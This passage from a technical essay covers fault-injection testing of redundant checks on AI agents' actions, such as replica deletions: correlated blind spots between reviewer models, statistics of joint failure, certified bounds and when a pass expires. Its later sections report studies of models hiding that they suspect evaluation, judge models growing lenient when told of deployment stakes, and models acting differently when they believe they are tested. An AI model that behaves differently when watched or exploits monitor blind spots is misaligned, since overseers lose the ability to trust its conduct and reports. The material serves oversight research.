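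Each reviewer and each writer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so differences in reviewer skill and draft difficulty cancel out. For the counts from Xiang and colleagues, this gives (70% + 36% − 21% − 70%) / 2, or about 8 percentage points. The direction fits a shared blind spot, but with only ten failed Claude drafts, the result could easily be chance. The figures also count a bug as missed if the reviewer noticed it but repaired it badly.

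Ghanem's ratio of miss rates, ρ, would be misleading on the same data. Claude reviewing Claude would score 70% / 21% = 3.3, which suggests strong coupling, and Codex reviewing Codex would score 36% / 70% = 0.5, which suggests the opposite. But both reviewers left seven of the ten failed Claude drafts unfixed, so these drafts were probably just harder to repair. The ratio is reliable only if the two sets of flaws are about equally difficult.

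*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) offers more direct evidence of blind spots. It reports tests in which models judged solutions from themselves, from their own model family and from other families. The verifiers were biased towards accepting wrong answers from themselves and their own family. Across all pairs, a verifier was also more likely to accept a wrong answer if its own solutions resembled the other model's. Similarity between families varied, and choosing a dissimilar verifier from another family made checking more reliable. This fits Bhardwaj and colleagues' finding that changing the model mattered but the vendor's name did not.

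A fresh session removes a different source of coupling, the conversation in which the author justified the work. It doesn't help if the reviewer infers correct behaviour from the faulty work. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests after reading code with a bug. On average, only 2.98% of their tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the corrected version. Many others did the reverse, because the models had treated the bug as intended behaviour.

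Sion and April's verifier reduced this risk by writing its first tests before it saw the code. In the fresh Claude session, 27 detections came only from tests based on the specification, 7 came only from tests written after reading the code, and 186 came from both kinds. A reviewer of the replica deletion could do the same by stating, before reading the agent's proposal, which evidence would justify deleting a replica.

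A team choosing a second reviewer needs to know how many of the first reviewer's misses the second would catch. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20% of bad proposals. Another session of the same model would also miss 20%, and four-fifths of those would be the same proposals, so 16% would get past both. A weaker outside model that misses half of all bad proposals, independently of the first reviewer, would let only 10% past the pair. The outside model is the better choice as long as it misses fewer than 80% of bad proposals.

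That calculation leaves out false alarms, which can cancel the benefit. Song attributed 187 of 1,995 incorrect reports from outside reviewers to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool specific to Claude did not exist. A false alarm wastes someone's time if the reviewer can only flag problems, but a reviewer that can rewrite the work, as Codex could, may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

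### Checks that a model wrote

A model may have written the rule check, even though the check does not run on one. Suppose one model writes both the script that proposes deletions and the rule check that approves them, and in both it treats a missing reading as zero queries. Even if the two programs have separate files, accounts and permissions, the check will approve deleting a busy replica whenever the monitoring feed goes down.

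*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls this the most consequential open problem in its work on programs that decide whether an agent has finished a task. In its design, the agent cannot alter the checking program, so the two are structurally independent, but their errors can still be correlated. A model with a systematic blind spot can omit a case from the work and also write a check that doesn't look for it, and the record of the check will look entirely valid.

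In a proposed experiment, which its proposers have not run, model A would write faulty versions of some work. The tester would run these against checks written by A and then against checks written by model B, with the same tasks and budget. If more of A's faults got past A's checks than past B's, there would be reason to record which model wrote each check and flag cases where the same model also wrote the work, much as an organisation flags a conflict of interest.

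As described, the experiment could not distinguish a blind spot in A from greater skill in B. The tester would also need faults from B, and would need to run each model's checks on both sets of faults so that the formula for b applies. If B's checks miss fewer faults than A's checks do, by the same margin on both sets, then B simply writes better checks. The faults should also include mistakes that each model made while trying to do the work correctly, because a model can deliberately plant only the errors it knows about.

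## What the results allow one to claim, and for how long

A campaign of planted faults produces counts of how often each check caught the fault and how often they all missed it. Turning those counts into a claim about a working pipeline requires the fault's natural frequency, which the campaign cannot measure. The claim holds only until the pipeline changes.

### Scoring a campaign

Suppose two reviewers must both approve the deletion of a database replica, and every run presents a proposal they should reject. The monitoring feed contains the planted fault in half of the runs and is accurate in the other half. Let a be the share of runs with the fault in which both reviewers approve, and b the share of runs without the fault in which both approve. The rise in joint failure is a − b.

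In the earlier example, false evidence misleads one reviewer 90% of the time and the other 80% of the time. For these reviewers, a is 72% and b is 0.25%, so switching the fault on raises joint failure by 71.75 percentage points.

A rise alone does not establish coupling. If the fault reaches only the first reviewer, joint approvals still go up, from 0.25% to 4.5%, because that reviewer now errs more often. The scorer therefore has to look at each reviewer's own miss rate. In He and Yu's split of the covariance, the part due to a shared fault that is present with probability q works out as

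q(1 − q) × d₁ × d₂,

where d₁ and d₂ are the rises in the two checks' miss rates when the fault is on. If either rise is zero, the fault does not couple the checks.

Runs that end without a verdict need their own category. Bhardwaj and colleagues mark an action as "unevaluated" when the evaluation breaks down, because counting it as a success or a failure would distort the rates. Excluding such runs can also distort the rates. In one part of their study, 1,365 of 2,000 runs gave no usable response, mostly because the model returned no text, and they warn that those runs might have failed more often than the remaining 635. A tester can show how much the missing runs could change the miss rate by computing it twice, first counting them all as misses and then as catches.

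### How often the fault occurs naturally

The campaign estimates joint failure with the fault and without it. The overall rate is

q·a + (1 − q)·b,

where q is the share of bad proposals that arrive with the fault present in ordinary operation. With the two reviewers above, the answer depends heavily on q:

| Natural frequency of the fault (q) | Overall joint failure | Share of joint failures that involve the fault |
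|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.32% | 22% |
| 1% | 0.97% | 74% |
| 10% | 7.43% | 97% |

Since a and b describe bad proposals, q should be the share of bad proposals for which the feed is false. It is easy to use the share of all proposals by mistake. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 proposals and the feed is false for ten of them. Those ten proposals are bad as a result, and another 90 are bad for other reasons. The feed is then false for 10% of the bad proposals but only 0.1% of all proposals. With the correct figure of 10%, the team should expect about seven wrongful deletions, whereas with 0.1% it would expect fewer than one.

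Incident records probably understate q for shared faults, because a fault that every check misses may never become an incident. A random sample of readings compared with an anchor record is a better source. If 3,000 sampled feed readings all match the database engine's own status, the feed is false at most about 0.1% of the time, at 95% confidence. To get q, the team still has to convert that rate into a share of bad proposals.

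### How many trials are enough

Suppose an independent check misses 5% of a certain kind of fault, as measured in runs where the fault could not reach that check. If the check now misses the fault in all three of three varied trials, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. That is strong evidence of a dependence, provided the tester picked the route beforehand. Among 40 independent routes, the chance of at least one such streak is still only about 0.5%.

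A check with miss rate p catches n faults in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For three catches, that rate is about 63%, so they are only weak evidence that the check is reliable.

| Trials, with no misses | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
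| 299 | 1% |

A single miss in 30 trials raises the upper limit on a check's miss rate from 9.5% to 14.9%. For a pair of checks, 30 trials with no joint failure are consistent with a joint failure rate of up to 9.5%, which is 38 times the 0.25% expected from two independent checks that each miss 5%. Ruling out a rate above 0.25% would take about 1,200 trials with no joint failure. A small campaign can therefore show that two checks are strongly coupled, but it can't confirm that they are independent.

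These calculations assume that each trial is a fresh draw from the kind of fault being tested. Running the same false query count on the same proposal 30 times shows how consistently the check handles that one case, and the 9.5% limit applies only to that case. Suppose a tester plants ten different faults ten times each, and the results of any two runs with the same fault have a correlation of 0.8. By the formula for effective votes, the 100 runs are equivalent to 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 12 independent trials. To raise that number, the tester has to vary the false value, its place in the pipeline, its wording and the proposal.

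Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their data for a related problem, correlation between consecutive missions. At worst, 1,000 of their missions carried as much information as about 870 independent ones. But their generators produced missions from varied seeds, so the loss is likely to be much larger in a campaign that reuses a few planted faults.

How the tester chooses the faults also limits the claim. Faults chosen to expose weaknesses, like those in Xu and Tao's experiment, do not show how often a check catches faults in normal use. Even faults chosen neutrally can mislead if their proportions differ from those of natural faults. Suppose a check catches 95% of stale readings and 50% of plausible wrong values. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 72.5%. If nine in ten natural faults are stale readings and the rest are plausible wrong values, the rate in normal use is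 90.5%. The tester should report a rate for each kind of fault and weight the rates by natural frequency where incident data allow it.

### When a measure of dependence reverses the order

Teams often want to compare two pairs of checks and keep the less dependent pair. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that several common statistics can rank the pairs incorrectly when the checks fail at different rates. These include the Jaccard overlap (the number of cases where both checks fail divided by the number where at least one fails) and φ (the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes).

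Consider two invented pairs, each tested on 1,000 bad proposals:

| | Pair X | Pair Y |
|---|---|---|
| First check misses | 200 | 200 |
| Second check misses | 200 | 500 |
| Both miss | 120 | 190 |
| Jaccard overlap | 43% | 37% |
| φ | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Odds ratio | 13.5 | 30 |

Pair X looks more dependent than pair Y by overlap and by φ, even though the second check in pair Y misses 190 of the 200 proposals that the first one misses. Pair Y's overlap is low because its second check also misses 310 proposals that the first one catches. With miss counts of 200 and 500, the overlap could not exceed 200 / 500 = 40% even if the second check missed everything the first one did. Pair Y is close to that limit, while pair X could have reached 100%. Unequal miss counts do not limit the odds ratio in this way.

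This happened in the handoff experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, where the weaker substitute model lowered the overlap by failing more often on its own, and again when they replaced the first agent with Grok 4.5, which rarely failed. In the second case, the overlap dropped from 79% to 29%, while the odds ratio rose from about 107 to about 1,490. They advise against reading the higher odds ratio as stronger coupling, since it rests on only 33 joint failures and the two settings differ too much.

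They had registered Kendall's τ before the experiment and decided to lead with the odds ratio only after seeing the reversal. They disclose this and report all the statistics. A team can avoid the problem by choosing its measure in advance and publishing how often both checks failed, only the first failed, only the second failed, and neither failed. Neither the odds ratio nor correlation can replace the joint failure rate.

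### A bound that assumes nothing about dependence

Sometimes a team knows how often each part of a pipeline fails, and how often some parts fail together, but has never run all of them on the same cases. For this situation, Bhardwaj and colleagues compute the worst result that the measurements allow, because multiplying the individual rates would assume that the parts fail independently.

Their example has four workers running on the same model, and the quantity of interest is the probability that all four succeed. The inputs are each worker's success rate and the rate at which each pair succeeds together, which makes 4 + 6 = 10 rates. The method then proceeds as follows:

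1. Put a confidence interval around each rate, wide enough that all ten intervals are correct together with at least 95% confidence.
2. List the 16 possible combinations of success and failure, and give each one an unknown probability.
3. Require that these probabilities are not negative, add up to 1 and agree with every interval. For instance, the probabilities of all combinations in which workers 1 and 2 succeed must add up to a value inside the interval for that pair.
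4. Find the set of probabilities that makes "all four succeed" as unlikely as possible.

Each requirement limits a sum of unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The minimum is the certified floor. If the missions are independent draws, the true probability is at least that high with 95% confidence, however the workers' failures depend on each other.

Individual success rates alone can leave the floor at zero. If four workers each succeed on 75% of the missions, each could fail on a different quarter, and then all four would never succeed on the same mission. Rates for pairs rule out some of these arrangements, and rates for triples rule out more. On 717 missions, the four individual rates and six pair rates gave a floor of 0.2455. Adding the four rates for triples raised it to 0.4116, with the same workers and missions.

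The observed rate in those missions was 0.5328. Because all four workers had run on every mission, a direct count would have given a floor of about 0.50, better than either certified figure. The method is therefore most useful when a direct count is impossible, for example because each case in the logs passed through only two or three of the checks.

A bad proposal gets past redundant checks only if all of them miss it, so the team would instead calculate the highest probability of that happening that the measured rates allow. Suppose three checks each miss 5% of bad proposals, and every pair misses 2% together. If these rates are exact, all three miss at most 2% together. The individual rates alone would give a limit of 5%, and assuming independence would give an estimate of 0.0125%. The same mathematics applies here, but Bhardwaj and colleagues computed their certified figures for joint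 success.

They also explain why they don't fit a standard model of dependence to the data. In a simulation, they built a distribution that matched such a model in every individual and pairwise rate but had a 33% probability of joint success instead of the model's 39%. A 95% floor should be at or below the true value in about 95% of campaigns. The fitted model's floor was at or below it in 36% of campaigns with 250 missions and in 1% of those with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. The linear program's floor was at or below the true value in every campaign.

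### Why a pass expires

Bhardwaj and colleagues certify each floor only for a specific mix of missions, set of model versions and arrangement of agents. A new model version invalidates the floor. Their data do not show how quickly a floor becomes unreliable as the work drifts from the tested mix.

Teams often look at results after every run and stop once they look good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. They can instead use a running score that stays valid whenever they stop. For example, such a score could test whether a check catches more than 80% of planted faults. The score starts at 1, each catch multiplies it by 1.125, and each miss halves it. The team may claim success once the score reaches 20, which takes at least 26 catches. If the chance of a catch never exceeds 80%, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This limit makes the result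 statistically valid but does not show that it still describes the current check.

This certificate does not lapse once issued. Bhardwaj and colleagues fed 340 consecutive failures into a process that had already passed, and it remained certified. That is mathematically correct because the 5% limit covers the whole sequence, but it would mislead anyone who thought the certificate described the current system. A team using such a score has to set its own expiry date and start a new score after a change.

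Czerwinski describes how a passing result can become outdated without any visible sign. Two lookups are separate in June, and the test confirms it. In July somebody adds a cache that serves both. The comparison still finds matching answers, but it now compares the cache with itself.

Czerwinski advises retesting at least monthly and after any of six changes, and naming a person responsible for acting on a failure. This is one practitioner's judgement, with no data to support the list or the monthly interval. The table pairs each change with a suitable test.

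| Change | How it can couple the checks | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New shared cache | Both paths read one stored copy | False value in the cache |
| New retrieval source | One source feeds both paths | False entry in that source |
| New router | Requests that took separate paths now overlap | False value on the overlapping part |
| New rule store | The rule that decides which path runs has moved | Changed rule |
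| New log format | The checks compare different fields than before | Falsified log entry |
| New model family | The models may have training in common | Errors planted in the work under review |

The list works only for changes that somebody notices. A provider may update a model under the same name, much as seven of the tools in the *ProbeID* study changed their behaviour without a new version number. The monthly test guards against such changes. If a coupling appears at a random time and the test always finds it, the coupling goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average.

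The test harness also decays. Czerwinski lists three ways this happens: people stop running it, a software update breaks the injector, or someone reorganises the test data so that the fault no longer changes anything. The last two can look like a pass if the scorer counts the absence of a problem as success. Czerwinski recommends regularly feeding the harness a fault that must set off the alarm. The single-path runs described earlier do this in every batch, so a team that includes them in each retest does not need to schedule separate harness checks.

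### Planted faults for human reviewers

A person is often the last check before an action that is hard to undo. In the comments below Czerwinski's post, Raffaele Zarrelli, who works on memory for AI agents, asks whether that person needs testing too. Czerwinski agrees, and distinguishes whether reviewers can find a planted contradiction without a hint from whether they still look for one after many clean cases. Testing the second requires varying the place, wording and timing of the fault. He suggests that an outside scheduler set a minimum rate of planted faults, so that reviewers can't postpone the test in a busy week, and add extra faults after a long run of approvals. He has not tested these proposals.

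Airports have done something similar for years. Real weapons and bombs are so rare in baggage that screeners become less likely to report one when it appears. Threat image projection inserts a recorded X-ray of a threat into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as if it were real and then learns whether the response was right. Besides measuring performance, the system makes threats appear more often and gives feedback that the job otherwise lacks. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

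Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined whether planted threats look real. At one European airport, screeners detected 88% of them. For the study, 51 professional screeners rated 600 of the images, with at least 12 ratings per image. After correcting for the extra images in the sample that screeners had missed, 24% of the images had a visible flaw in how the threat was placed or aligned, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the scene was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. At least one of these problems affected 34% of the images.

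Of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% looked flawed or implausible, compared with 8% of those projected onto a bag, probably because the software has more ways to hide an object convincingly among the other objects in a bag.

Unrealistic images can inflate the hit rate, and Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners may learn to search for the flaws instead of the threats. The possible inflation is limited, because even if screeners caught all of the unrealistic 34%, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. The raters had also just had an hour of instruction on such flaws, so they may have noticed more of them than screeners do at work.

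Two lessons also apply to people who approve an agent's actions. Planted proposals should match real ones in format, timing and supporting evidence, and a few experienced reviewers should rate a sample for realism before anyone relies on the scores. The hit rate is measured on reviewers who know that faults are planted and see them regularly, so it may fall if the team stops planting them and bad proposals become rare again. In an approval queue, unlike in a sandbox, something other than the reviewer has to stop a planted action from running if the reviewer approves it. The team should also track rejections of sound proposals, as it should with automated checks.

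Zarrelli proposes taking a person off a path only after the automated check has caught planted faults there. Given the sample sizes above, that decision should rest on far more than a handful of catches.

### Does a model that suspects a test check more carefully?

Language models can also notice that a situation looks artificial. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that oversight relies on are weakening. According to a news report on that work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test. A reviewer model would probably be similarly suspicious of a planted fault in a sandbox, but this is an inference, because the test examined the model's own behavior.

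A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI results for two earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When asked afterwards, however, it identified the evaluation in 45.5% of cases, up from 12.5%. Searching a reviewer's written reasoning for words like "test" would therefore miss many of the cases in which it suspected one.

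It is less clear whether suspicion changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. One study it reviews found that reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions, and another found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers altered models' internal activity to make the models treat a task as a test. On realistic tasks, the effect differed between models, and some became more willing to carry out harmful requests.

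All of these experiments concern models that act or answer. The closest evidence on models that check others' work comes from *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), in which three models judged 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The study varied one sentence in the judges' instructions, which described the consequences of the verdict for the model under review. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses without that sentence and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. None of its 4,560 written explanations mentioned the consequences.

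The judges were more lenient or unchanged in 58 of 72 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues calculate that chance would rarely produce such a count, but they treat the comparisons as independent, although many reuse the same responses and judges, and they count unchanged results as lenient. The evidence for a shift is therefore weaker than their figure suggests. The experiment also tested how judges behave when they know the stakes, not when they suspect a test. It does show that the framing of a task can change the verdict on identical content, and that higher stakes do not necessarily make judges more careful.

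No published study appears to have measured whether a checker is more careful when it suspects a test. If it is, a campaign in an obvious sandbox will underestimate joint failure, and a pass will be too optimistic. A miss would then be even stronger evidence, since the checker failed despite taking more care. If suspicion instead makes a checker more lenient, because it assumes that nothing real is at stake, the campaign will overestimate joint failure.

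A team could measure how obvious signs of a test affect its own reviewers by planting the same faults in two versions of the sandbox. One version would contain signs like a server called "test-db" and invented company names, and the other would replay a real case with only the planted value changed. The team should also send sound proposals through both versions. It would need about 200 varied faults in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 90% and 80%.
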